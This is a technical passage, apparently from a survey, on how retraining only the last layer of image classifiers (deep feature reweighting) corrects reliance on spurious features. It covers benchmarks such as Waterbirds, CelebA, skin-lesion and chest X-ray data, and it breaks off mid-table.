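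Without group labels, a simple substitute is to tune for worst-class accuracy, which only requires class labels. LaBonte and colleagues found in 2024 that this was good enough for choosing how to balance the classes. It is less promising for finding minority examples, because a small group hardly affects its class's accuracy. Blond men are 6% of the blond people in CelebA's validation set, so raising their accuracy from 40% to 90% would raise the class's accuracy by only three points.

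## When is changing only the last layer not enough?

A new last layer can only use what the embedding contains, however good the reweighting set is. Retraining can fail because ERM never learned the core feature well, because the network computes the core feature in an earlier layer but loses it before the last one, or because the spurious feature remains in the embedding and causes errors later. These problems need different remedies, and low worst-group accuracy (WGA) does not show which one is present.

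### A core feature that ERM did not learn

A network can learn the core feature during pretraining on ImageNet or during ERM on the benchmark. Kirichenko and colleagues removed each stage in turn and then applied DFR. The table shows WGA in per cent for a ResNet-50.

| Training of the feature extractor | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, after DFR | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, after DFR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
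| ImageNet, then the benchmark | 74.9 | 92.9 | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| Benchmark only | 6.9 | 53.9 | 39.8 | 85.0 |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7 | – | 73.1 |

ImageNet pretraining adds 39 points on Waterbirds but only about three on CelebA. Training on the benchmark adds four on Waterbirds and 15 on CelebA. ImageNet's many bird photographs help with Waterbirds but not CelebA, and a network can learn to predict ImageNet's labels without learning hair colour.

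Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the poor result without pretraining to the size of Waterbirds. They consider its 4,795 training images, compared with 162,770 in CelebA, too few to learn useful features from random weights. The base model's average accuracy of 88.0% on data with the training proportions supports this explanation. A classifier using only the background would get 95%, so the network had not even learned the spurious feature properly. After the refit, WGA was barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

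Size is probably only part of the explanation. In another of their experiments, networks trained from random weights on only the small balanced sets reached a WGA of 77.8% on CelebA and 35.6% on Waterbirds. Hair colour therefore seems much easier to learn from a few images than the difference between waterbirds and landbirds.

### Noise in the core feature

More data does not always help, because ERM can neglect a core feature that predicts the training labels less reliably than the spurious one. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022) analysed this in *Freeze then Train*, using a two-layer linear network with unlimited training data. The network predicts a number $y$ instead of a class, which makes the mathematics easier.

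In their model, the core feature $u$ differs from $y$ by random noise with variance $\eta_c^2$, for example because some labels are wrong. During training, the spurious feature $v$ differs from $y$ by noise with variance $\eta_s^2$, which is small when the correlation is strong. The prediction with the lowest training error is a weighted average of the two:

$$\alpha u+(1-\alpha)v,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2+\eta_s^2}$$

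ERM gives more weight to the less noisy feature, but it uses both because averaging two noisy measurements is more accurate than using either alone. This is why ERM still learns core features when an easier cue is available.

In the simplest case, the embedding consists of this one mixture, and the new last layer can only rescale it. On test data the spurious feature is pure noise, unrelated to $y$. To restore the core feature to full strength, the layer has to divide by $\alpha$, which gives

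$$u+\frac{\eta_c^2}{\eta_s^2}\,v$$

The expected squared error is then

$$\eta_c^2\left(1+\frac{\eta_c^2}{\eta_s^2}\right)$$

whereas a perfect predictor would have an error of $\eta_c^2$. If the core noise has a quarter of the variance of the spurious noise, the refit has 1.25 times the lowest possible error. If the two are equal, it has twice the lowest possible error.

Ye and colleagues prove that the same factor is an upper bound for wider networks after long training if the core feature is less noisy than the spurious one. If the core feature is noisier, they prove a lower bound on the error, which becomes much larger than the optimum as $\eta_s$ shrinks relative to $\eta_c$. If the spurious feature predicts the label perfectly, $\alpha$ is zero and the mixture contains no core feature. This fits the earlier MNIST-CIFAR result, where the refit last layer could hardly distinguish cars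 from trucks after training on data with a 100% correlation.

Waterbirds is a favourable case for retraining only the last layer. Ye and colleagues put its core noise at 0% and its spurious noise at 5%, the share of birds on the "wrong" background. The true core noise is somewhat higher because some birds are mislabelled. A dataset with 10% wrong labels and a spurious cue that matches the recorded label 95% of the time would be unfavourable.

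They also tested the prediction on Dominoes images with a network pretrained on ImageNet, varying the noise in both halves of the image. ERM training improved accuracy after the refit when the core half was less noisy and reduced it when the core half was noisier. In the second case, a practitioner would do better to refit the pretrained network's last layer without first training the network on the task.

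Their remedy, Freeze then Train, protects some features from ERM:

1. Start with a pretrained network and find the most prominent features in the new dataset by a method that does not use labels, such as principal component analysis.
2. Freeze those features.
3. Train the remaining features with labels, by ERM or a more robust method.
4. Refit the last layer on data without the spurious correlation.

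The first step of Freeze then Train ignores the labels, so a strong spurious correlation cannot stop it from learning a noisy core feature. However, a method without labels learns whatever varies most between images, so it could miss a subtle core feature. On three spurious-correlation datasets, Freeze then Train beat other algorithms by an average of 1.4, 0.3 and 4.1 points, and by at most 4.5, 0.4 and 9 points. The gains were large only in some settings, as the theory predicts.

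Another approach is to change the loss during the main training run. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) reports that DFR improved when the base model was trained with spectral decoupling, a loss designed to produce better features when the data contain spurious correlations.

### A core feature lost before the last layer

Each layer of a network passes on only part of what it receives. A layer trained on skewed data may discard a core feature because a spurious feature makes it nearly redundant. The core feature would then be available in the middle of the network but missing from the embedding.

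Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, tried to recover such features by fitting the new linear layer to outputs from layers throughout the network. They adapted Head2Toe, a method for transferring a trained network to a new task, into a two-stage procedure that follows ordinary ERM training.

In the first, they join the outputs of all layers into one long vector and fit a linear classifier to it on group-balanced data. If $W_j$ contains the weights of feature $j$ for every class, the objective is

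$$\min_W\;\sum_i \ell_i(W)\;+\;\lambda\sum_j \lVert W_j\rVert_2$$

This penalty is called the group lasso, where "group" means the weights of one feature, not a group of examples. It works like the L1 penalty in DFR, but sets all the weights of a feature to zero together. The length $\lVert W_j\rVert_2$ then serves as a relevance score, and only the features with the highest scores are kept. The second stage fits a new linear layer to those features on balanced data. The rest of the network stays frozen in both stages.

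They compared this with deep feature reweighting (DFR) and with a variant that adjusts only the scale and shift parameters in the network's batch-normalisation layers. HAM10000 is a collection of skin-lesion images. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) in per cent, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Benchmark | DFR | Scale and shift only | Features from all layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
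| CelebA | 86.0 ± 0.7 | 85.5 ± 0.7 | 88.6 ± 0.5 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 90.9 ± 0.5 |
| HAM10000 | 67.3 ± 2.6 | 53.6 ± 2.8 | 69.7 ± 1.8 |

The all-layer method gained 2.6 points on CelebA and lost 1.9 on Waterbirds, and both differences are large compared with the variation between runs. The 2.4-point gain on HAM10000 is less certain. The CelebA gain is relative to a weak baseline, since the all-layer method's 88.6% is about what Kirichenko and colleagues reported for standard DFR. Hameed and colleagues call their Waterbirds result very close to DFR's and suggest that the dataset is simple enough for ImageNet features to do well. If the features the last layer already receives are sufficient, adding thousands more only gives it more chances to fit accidental patterns.

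Most of the features they selected came from late layers, and very few from early ones. This suggests that the embedding had not lost much. When they selected features using unbalanced data, more came from early layers, which they attribute to strong spurious features in those layers. Balanced data therefore matter for choosing features as well as for weighting them.

The step just before the last layer can also lose information. A ResNet-50 computes its embedding by averaging over 49 positions in the image, so if a bird fills five of them, the background dominates the average. *Deep Attention Reweighting* replaces this average with a learned weighting of the positions, fitted after the main training run with the convolutional layers frozen. It outperformed DFR, including on the base model trained with spectral decoupling. Weighting by position should help more when the core and spurious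 features are in different places, as with a bird and its background, than when they overlap.

### Why retraining more layers did worse

If the later layers lose useful features, retraining those layers might help. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this in 2022, retraining different parts of the network from scratch on the balanced validation data. The weight counts below follow from the structure of a ResNet-50 with a two-class output.

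| Part retrained | Weights to fit | Waterbirds WGA | CelebA WGA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Last layer | 2,049 | 93.1 | 88.3 |
| Last two layers | 1.1 million | 93.1 | 87.2 |
| Last residual block and last layer | 4.5 million | 90.7 | 83.0 |
| All layers | 23.5 million | 35.6 | 77.8 |

This is consistent with the CelebA gain from all-layer reweighting, which keeps every feature that ERM learned from 162,770 images and only changes how much each one counts. Retraining a block from scratch instead discards the block's features and learns new ones from 728 images. The falling scores show that a small balanced set is not enough to relearn a large part of the network. They don't show whether the original layers contained useful information that never reached the embedding.

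The starting weights matter a lot. In the earlier experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained all layers on the balanced images, and starting from ImageNet weights instead of random weights raised WGA by 54 points on Waterbirds and seven points on CelebA.

A compromise is to adjust only some layers, starting from their trained values. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) found that when a network must adapt to a new kind of data, tuning a few neighbouring layers could beat tuning the whole network. The best layers to tune depend on how the new data differ from the old. If only the first layer needs to change, tuning the others as well lets them overfit the small new dataset. One automatic rule in the study also outperformed tuning everything. It tunes the layers with the highest relative gradient norm, meaning those whose gradients are largest relative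 to their weights.

No single layer seems to be responsible for a network's reliance on spurious correlations. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) divided four kinds of image network into six blocks each. They trained networks in parallel pairs, with some blocks shared between the two. The shared blocks learned from one version of the data, either clean or skewed, while the second network's remaining blocks learned from the other. They then compared error rates on clean test images to measure how much each set of blocks contributed to the harm from the skewed data.

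A block trained on skewed data can add error in two ways. Spurious feature encoding is the extra error caused by the block making the spurious feature easier for later layers to use. Core feature forgetting is the extra error that remains when later layers learn from clean data but must use the output of the block trained on skewed data. Early blocks contributed mostly to encoding and late blocks mostly to forgetting. In the results for CIFAR-10 images with a watermark, no block accounted for all of either effect, and none contributed much more than the others.

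The forgetting in late blocks supports the idea behind all-layer reweighting, but the pattern varied a lot between settings. In pretrained networks, the dataset and architecture explained 87% of the variation in where encoding happened, while the optimiser and the strength of the skew explained 62% of the variation in where forgetting happened. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that methods aimed at particular layers should be specific to the dataset and architecture. Retraining the last layer, as DFR does, is a sensible default when labels are scarce, but their results give no reason to expect it to work best everywhere.

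### Spurious features that remain in the embedding

DFR can give a spurious feature less weight but cannot remove it from the embedding. This works well if the core and spurious features occupy different entries of the embedding. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this assumption. It analyses a small two-layer network that learns a simple spurious feature before a more complex core feature. In its experiments, the network kept the spurious feature after learning the core one, and separate sets of neurons computed the two. In such a network, DFR would work by finding the core neurons and giving them more weight.

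Real networks are less tidy. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert examined individual neurons (single numbers in the embedding) before and after DFR. They used Waterbirds and ISIC Skin, a set of skin-lesion photographs labelled benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign training images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. To balance the groups for the refit and the test, they pasted patches onto some malignant images.

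DFR set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero on ISIC Skin and 65% on Waterbirds, which leaves about 80 and 720 neurons in use. Le and colleagues then made maps of the image regions that activate individual neurons, and found three patterns:

- Some neurons respond to the patch or to irrelevant areas such as the image border. They found these among the neurons with zero weight.
- Some respond only to the lesion, even when there is a patch. DFR gives them large weights.
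- Some respond to the lesion when it is alone but to the patch when there is one. DFR keeps some of these too.

Neurons that respond to both features are a problem for any linear layer. The two-feature example from earlier shows when the layer can correct for them. There, a classifier that used only the core feature $c$ was right 84.1% of the time in every group. Suppose that the embedding contains $c+a$ instead of $c$. A classifier that predicts class +1 when $c+a>0$ is right 97.7% of the time when the spurious feature $a$ matches the class, but only 50% of the time when it does not. If another neuron contains $a$ alone, the new layer can subtract it:

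$$(c+a)-a=c$$

Accuracy then returns to 84.1% in every group, so a non-zero weight on a purely spurious neuron can be useful. But subtraction does not work for a neuron that switches from responding to the lesion to responding to the patch, because its output contains no information about the lesion once a patch is present. The last layer then has to use other neurons for those images.

Maps of the whole network's attention were consistent with this. After DFR, the model focused more on the lesion but still responded to the patch in some images. This evidence is limited because Le and colleagues show only a few examples and do not count how many neurons respond to both features. They also warn that activation maps may be inaccurate and that results on one dataset may not hold for others.

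Their accuracy figures provide further evidence that the patch still matters.

| ISIC Skin group | ERM | After DFR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

The refitted model is 18 points more accurate on benign lesions with a patch than on those without one, and 13 points more accurate on malignant lesions with a patch than on those without. If it ignored patches, its accuracy within each class should be about the same with and without them. One possible reason for the gap is that the patches on benign lesions are real, while those on malignant lesions were pasted in. The new layer may have learned to tell real patches from pasted ones and to use the difference to predict the class. That difference would be a new spurious feature, introduced by the way the balanced set was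 made.

The table also shows why every group needs checking after a refit. Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest ERM accuracy, and report that its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. By the usual definition, WGA rose only to 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch became the worst group.

### Training another layer on skewed data

A spurious feature that the refitted layer ignores may still cause problems if someone reuses the network. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) tested this in *BiasFlow* with a ResNet-18 on CelebA. They trained networks by several methods, froze the feature extractors, and fitted a new last layer to each on the original skewed training data. In a separate test, they continued ordinary training of the whole network on the skewed data for 30 more passes.

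They also propose a remedy, BiasFlow Regularization, which adds a penalty while the feature extractor is training. For each class $y$, it measures the distance between the average embeddings of examples with and without the spurious feature:

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{y}\frac{\lVert\mu_{y,1}-\mu_{y,0}\rVert^2}{d}$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $d$ is the length of the embedding, and $\mu_{y,1}$ and $\mu_{y,0}$ are the two averages. On CelebA, the penalty pulls the average embedding of blond men towards that of blond women, and does the same for people who are not blond.

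The table gives WGA in per cent, without and with the penalty.

| Method | Its own last layer | Fresh layer, skewed data | Whole network, 30 more passes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 43.9 / 54.6 | 40.0 / 44.6 | 40.9 / 42.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1 / 82.2 | 36.5 / 42.2 | 42.8 / 44.8 |
| DFR | 80.6 / 81.9 | 42.2 / 44.4 | 43.7 / 63.5 |
| Group DRO | 86.3 / 88.0 | 40.7 / 64.1 | 42.6 / 44.4 |

Without the penalty, a fresh layer had a WGA of about 40% whichever method had trained the extractor. A layer fitted to skewed data learns to use the spurious feature if it can, as in the two-feature example. Deng and colleagues point out that this low WGA is not a fault in the DFR classifier. That classifier still has a WGA of 80.6% if used unchanged, but DFR does not repair the feature extractor. Group DRO largely fails to repair it too, even though it trains the whole network.

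A linear classifier could predict gender, the spurious feature, from the embeddings with an accuracy of 93.2% for ERM, 91.9% for DFR and 92.5% for group DRO. With the penalty, accuracy fell to 80.0%, 67.5% and 72.2%. Always answering "female" would be right about 60% of the time, so the embeddings still contained some information about gender. The penalty only makes the groups' average embeddings equal, and the groups can still differ in other ways, such as how widely their embeddings spread.

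It is unclear how much the penalty protects a network from later skewed training. With group DRO, it raised the WGA of a fresh layer by 23 points, but this advantage almost disappeared when the whole network continued training. With DFR, the penalty helped much more when the whole network continued training than with a fresh layer. However, the 63.5% for DFR after further training has a standard deviation of 12.7 points over three runs, so chance may explain much of it.

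The remedy needs the spurious feature labelled throughout the training set, so it gives up one of DFR's main advantages. It also has trouble with very rare groups. A batch of 128 CelebA images contains about one blond man on average, and the penalty needs at least two examples to compute a new average for a group. In most batches, it therefore uses a stored average for blond men, which may be out of date.

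Removing one feature can damage others. After DFR training with the penalty, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 59.4% for lipstick and from 85.3% to 64.5% for heavy make-up, both of which are strongly associated with gender in CelebA. Accuracy for narrow eyes, which are hardly associated with gender, stayed at 85.1%. When several tasks share an extractor, it may be better to keep the spurious feature in the embedding, as long as the last layer is refit on balanced data for each task.

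Deng and colleagues reimplemented DFR, and their scores are not directly comparable with the original ones. Their table mistakenly lists DFR's published Waterbirds result, 92.9%, as its CelebA result. The published CelebA result is 88.3%, so their own 80.6% is closer to the original than the table suggests.

### How to tell the failures apart

A practitioner can start by comparing three models on the same group-balanced test data: the base model, the refitted model, and a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, if such data exist. Tsoy and Konstantinov use a similar comparison to divide the harm between the last layer and the feature extractor. With $e$ for the error rate of each model,

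$$e_{\text{base}}-e_{\text{clean}}=\underbrace{(e_{\text{base}}-e_{\text{refit}})}_{\text{last layer}}+\underbrace{(e_{\text{refit}}-e_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{feature extractor}}$$

On the harder Dominoes task described earlier, refitting the last layer recovered about nine of the 16 points, and the other seven could not be recovered by changing that layer alone. On ColorMNIST with a 95% correlation, refitting recovered 51 of 54 points of worst-group accuracy.

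If the refitted model does badly, the reweighting set may be too small. If refitting on half of it gives clearly lower worst-group accuracy, a larger balanced set will probably help, and there is no reason yet to think the features are the problem.

If more examples do not help, the next step is to fit linear layers to other parts of the network, using the same balanced data:

- **Features from all layers.** If these give a clearly higher WGA than the embedding alone, the network computes the core feature but loses it before the last layer. All-layer reweighting is then a suitable remedy.
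- **The pretrained network, before any training on the task.** If its embedding does better than that of the base model, ERM has made the features worse. Noisy labels are a likely cause, and Freeze then Train addresses this case.
- **Neither does better.** The network has probably not learned the core feature in a form that a linear layer can use. It needs more training data or pretraining on images closer to the task. Kirichenko and colleagues' results without pretraining on Waterbirds are an example.

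These comparisons need a large enough test set. On CelebA, the test set has so few blond men that the standard error is about as large as the gain Hameed and colleagues found from using all layers. Training with several random seeds does not reduce this error, because the test images stay the same.

A refitted model that does well may still use the spurious feature. The most direct test is to change that feature and keep the rest of the image the same, for example by putting the same bird on a different background, and count how many predictions change. Comparing group accuracies is easier but less reliable, since one group may be harder than another for unrelated reasons. Predicting the spurious feature from the embedding does not show whether the model uses it, because the last layer may ignore information that a new classifier can find. That test, and fitting a new last layer to skewed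 data, matter only if someone plans to reuse the feature extractor or continue training it.

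## Does the method work outside the standard benchmarks?

DFR is easiest to apply to a dataset like CelebA, which has one known spurious feature and held-out examples of every group. On other datasets, researchers have had to make the balanced set artificially, balance something other than the usual groups, or do without balance.

### Backgrounds in ImageNet

Objects in ImageNet appear against too many kinds of background for anyone to list the groups. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore used artificial images from the Backgrounds Challenge, a 2020 test collection that sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes. One of its sets combines objects and backgrounds at random, so the background gives no information about the class and the images can replace a group-balanced set. Making these images requires someone to cut out the objects, but not to label the backgrounds.

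The feature extractor was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. With a new last layer fitted on 45,000 ordinary images, it classified 92% of objects correctly on a plain black background but only 86% on random backgrounds. As on Waterbirds, the embedding represented the object well, but the last layer misclassified some images because of their backgrounds.

Refitting on the random combinations improved accuracy on random backgrounds, black backgrounds and paintings used as backgrounds. The paintings are the hardest test because the reweighting set contained nothing like them. Refitting on equal numbers of random combinations and ordinary images preserved nearly all of the accuracy on ordinary images. Some loss was to be expected, since the background helps predict the class in those images.

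Refitting the last layer raised accuracy only slightly on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Even this gain appeared only when the reweighting set included all 45,000 images. The renditions differ from photographs in more than their backgrounds, so relying less on the background helps only a little.

### Texture and shape

Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tend to recognise objects by texture, whereas people usually go by shape. Geirhos and colleagues measured this in 2018 with images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. A network's shape bias is the share of these images it classifies by shape. The same researchers made Stylized ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which an image-processing method called style transfer removes the original textures.

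Kirichenko and colleagues used the stylised images as the reweighting set. The table compares their refits with networks trained on the same images throughout. ImageNet-C contains photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole network, ordinary images | 21.4 | 76.0 | 23.8 | 39.8 |
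| Whole network, stylised images | 81.4 | 60.3 | 26.9 | 38.1 |
| Whole network, both | 34.7 | 74.6 | 27.6 | 45.7 |
| Last layer refitted, stylised images | 34.0 | 65.1 | 24.6 | 36.7 |
| Last layer refitted, both | 30.6 | 74.5 | 27.2 | 40.7 |

Refitting the last layer on stylised images alone raised the shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained on such images from scratch, and lowered ImageNet accuracy by almost 11 points. Adding ordinary images to the reweighting set gave a much better trade-off, with a shape bias of 30.6% and a drop in accuracy of 1.5 points. This refit performed almost as well as training the whole network on the same mixture, except on corrupted images, where it was five points behind.

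Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the last layer largely determines the shape bias. They point to a ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on both stylized and ordinary images and then finetuned on ordinary ones. Its shape bias is only 20.5%, so it still classifies mostly by texture. But it does better than the standard network when reused for outlining objects, which suggests that its features contain more information about shape.

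The refits also show that the last layer does not fully explain the reliance on texture. Fitting the layer on stylised images does not reward use of the original textures, but the refitted layer still classified most of the conflicting images by something other than shape. The features themselves may mix texture with shape, in which case no new last-layer weights can fully separate them. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that the highest shape bias requires training from scratch.

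They repeated the mixed refit with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Its shape bias and accuracy on corrupted images improved, but its accuracy on ImageNet-R did not.

### Satellite images, where the groups are regions

Izmailov and colleagues tested DFR on FMOW, a collection of satellite images in which a classifier must recognise 62 types of building and land use. The groups are five world regions. Europe has 34,816 training images, while Africa has 1,582 and Oceania 1,641.

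A Waterbirds group combines a class with a background, so balancing the groups makes the background useless for predicting the class. An FMOW group is a region with all its classes. Balancing the regions gives each the same influence on the new layer, but building types that are more common in one region remain more common there. The aim is good accuracy in every region, and the classifier may use regional cues to achieve it.

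Balancing every combination of class and region would take far more data. There are 62 × 5 = 310 combinations, and Oceania, the smallest region in the validation set, has 693 images. Drawing 693 images from each region gives 3,465 images, about 11 per combination on average.

On FMOW, the refit raised accuracy in the worst region from 31.4% to 41.6%. Part of this gain comes from adapting to more recent images rather than from balancing the regions, because the training images date from before 2016 and the validation and test images from 2016 onwards. The group DRO results also suggest that the dates matter. The refit hardly improved the best group DRO models on the other benchmarks, but it raised one from 33.1% to 42.5% on FMOW. Izmailov and colleagues attribute that increase to the change of date. Refitting on validation images in their natural proportions would show how much of the gain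 comes from balancing the regions.

With a stronger network, ConvNeXt Small, the refit reached 50.6%, compared with 47.6% for the best entry on the benchmark's public leaderboard in 2022. The comparison is uneven because the leaderboard's standard rules do not allow training on the validation set.

Some findings from the standard benchmarks did not hold on FMOW. It was the only dataset on which weight decay seemed to improve the features. MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, helped on Waterbirds and CelebA, but on FMOW it lowered post-refit accuracy in the worst region from 42% to 30%. Izmailov and colleagues suspect that blending makes FMOW's detailed images too hard to learn from.

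### Chest X-rays, where one group has no examples

The second dataset in the same work, CXR-14, contains chest X-rays, and the task is to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Many patients with the condition also have a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat it, and networks learn to rely on the tube. As a result, they do much worse on patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain, and who are still waiting for treatment.

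The validation set has 10,714 images without a pneumothorax, 204 with a pneumothorax but no drain, and 300 with both. As far as Izmailov and colleagues know, no image shows a drain without a pneumothorax, so one of the four groups is empty. Subsampling and weighting cannot fix this. Whatever weights the images receive,

$$P(\text{pneumothorax}\mid\text{drain})=1$$

and a new layer will still learn that a drain means disease.

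Removing that link may not be necessary, because a model can rely on the drain without making errors on other patients. The relevant measure is accuracy on images without a drain. Izmailov and colleagues obtained the best results by retraining the last layer with ordinary logistic regression on the whole validation set, which is not DFR because the groups were not balanced.

They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. They calculated it separately for sick patients with and without a drain and reported the lower value. The refit raised it from 68.8% to 71.6%. Training the whole network with equal weight on the two classes gave 71.3%, so the refit did only slightly better than class weighting.

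DFR helped much more on the X-ray dataset of Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues described earlier, where a balanced set was available. The missing group probably explains much of the difference, although the measures and the diseases also differ.

### A comparison with very little data

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared DFR with four other correction methods under conditions they considered typical of medicine, where data are scarce and minority groups tiny. They used five sources of images:

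- **Squares:** artificial images in which the class depends on the brightness of a small square, and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background.
- **CelebA, smiling:** portraits with an added watermark, whose opacity is the spurious feature.
- **CelebA, blond:** the usual hair-colour task, with gender as the spurious feature.
- **Camelyon17:** microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer metastases. The spurious feature is the colour cast that distinguishes two hospitals.
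- **Follicles:** microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with the size of the follicle as the spurious feature.

Each source except Follicles supplied two sets of 1,000 images. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matches the class in 98% of the images in each class. In the asymmetric version, the feature is split evenly in one class and 98% to 2% in the other. Each minority group has eight training images and two validation images. Follicles has 1,507 images, with at least 93 training images per group. The networks were ResNet-18s trained from random weights.

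Two of DFR's competitors estimate a direction in the network's internal features that represents the spurious feature. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC finetunes the network to be less sensitive to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits images until the network changes its prediction, then asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. If it has not, CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. The last competitor is group DRO, which Delzer and Bender applied to the already trained network instead of using it to train from the start.

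The table gives average group accuracy (the mean of the four groups' accuracies) in per cent. All methods except CFKD used the true group labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 |
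| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 58.2 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 73.1 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 76.9 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 63.2 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 |

DFR came last in five of the nine settings and fourth in two more. Its average gain over the uncorrected network was about four points, compared with seven for group DRO and 19 for CFKD. It came first on asymmetric Camelyon17 and second on Follicles, where it had the highest WGA of any method (70.8%, up from 48.1%). On symmetric Blond, its WGA fell from 38.2% to 35.8%.

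The choice of reweighting set probably explains most of the poor results. Delzer and Bender wanted every method to have the same data, so they took DFR's balanced set from images already used to train the network. On every dataset except Follicles, this set had only 32 images, eight from each group. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and finetuning hardly changed the layer. On Follicles, the set had 372 images, and the network misclassified 18.4% of them before finetuning, so there were errors to correct. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that held-out images would likely have given better results.

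They also departed from standard DFR by finetuning the old layer without a penalty instead of fitting a new layer with a penalty. A new layer would not have stalled in the same way, because it would not have already fitted any of the 32 images. Eight images per group might still have been too few.

In Delzer and Bender's experiments, DFR reached 52.1% on symmetric Squares, while CFKD reached 94.5%. CFKD also finetuned only the last layer, starting from the same networks, so the embedding must have contained what a linear layer needed, and the problem must have been the data DFR used to fit that layer. These results count against their further suggestion that changing only the last layer may not be enough for simple features such as brightness, because earlier layers may separate them better.

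CFKD had a large advantage in this respect. It could generate up to four edited versions of every image, and the teacher that served as a substitute for a human expert was a network trained on balanced data. Bender also appears to have led the work that introduced CFKD, so the comparison is less independent for CFKD than for DFR.

Delzer and Bender reran the methods using labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) instead of true group labels. SpRAy maps the image regions that influenced each prediction, then clusters similar maps. It gave usable labels in only five of the nine settings, and in most cases a person had to pick out the clusters by eye. Some of the usable labels were still poor. On symmetric Smiling, only six of the 30 images that SpRAy assigned to one minority group belonged there.

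With these labels, DFR still improved on the uncorrected network in all five settings, by 0.7 to 3.6 points, though its gain on Follicles fell from 10.2 points to 3.6. Some of the changes have causes other than wrong labels. On asymmetric Squares, DFR's average group accuracy fell from 73.9% to 68.8% even though nearly all the labels were right. When a minority group has two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the choice of when to stop training depends heavily on chance.

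### Several spurious features at once

Delzer and Bender corrected one spurious feature at a time, but real data may contain several. Each additional binary feature doubles the number of groups, so two classes and three such features make 2 × 2³ = 16 groups. The smallest group shrinks much faster than the number of groups grows. Suppose that 20,000 held-out images are split evenly between two classes, and that each spurious feature matches the class 95% of the time, independently of the others. The smallest group in each class would then contain, on average, 500 images if there were one spurious feature and 1.25 if there were three.

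| Spurious features | Groups | Images in the smallest group | Images in a balanced draw |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 8 | 25 | 200 |
| 3 | 16 | about 1 | about 20 |

With three features, finding 100 images for the smallest group would take a pool of 1.6 million.

The refit doesn't strictly need equal groups, however, because the spurious features stop predicting the class once every combination of them is equally common in both classes. In the example with three features, the hardest combinations to balance are the two in which all three features point to the same class. Each has about 8,574 images of that class and one of the other. Without these two, six combinations remain, each with about 24 images of the rarer class, enough for a balanced set of about 285 images instead of 20. But the new layer is then not trained on the combinations that make up 86% of the data,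 so its accuracy on them needs checking.

CivilComments avoids the problem by letting its 16 groups overlap. If every combination of its eight identities counted separately, there would be 512 groups.

Someone who knows about only one of the features can balance only that one. Let $a$ be the known spurious feature, $b$ an unknown one and $c$ the core feature. The log-odds of class +1 split into two terms:

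$$\log\frac{P(+\mid a,b,c)}{P(-\mid a,b,c)}=\log\frac{P(+\mid a)}{P(-\mid a)}+\log\frac{P(b,c\mid +,a)}{P(b,c\mid -,a)}$$

Balancing the groups formed by the class and $a$ sets the first term to zero and leaves the second unchanged. With plenty of data, the weight on $b$ therefore stays the same, but it can do more harm than before because $a$ no longer offsets it.

Suppose we add a second spurious feature, $b$, to the earlier two-feature example, and it also matches the class 95% of the time. The original rule is then $2c+2.94a+2.94b$. Balancing $a$ alone gives $2c+2.94b$, which leaves the weight on $b$ unchanged.

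| Group | Share of data | Original rule | Only $a$ balanced | Both balanced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
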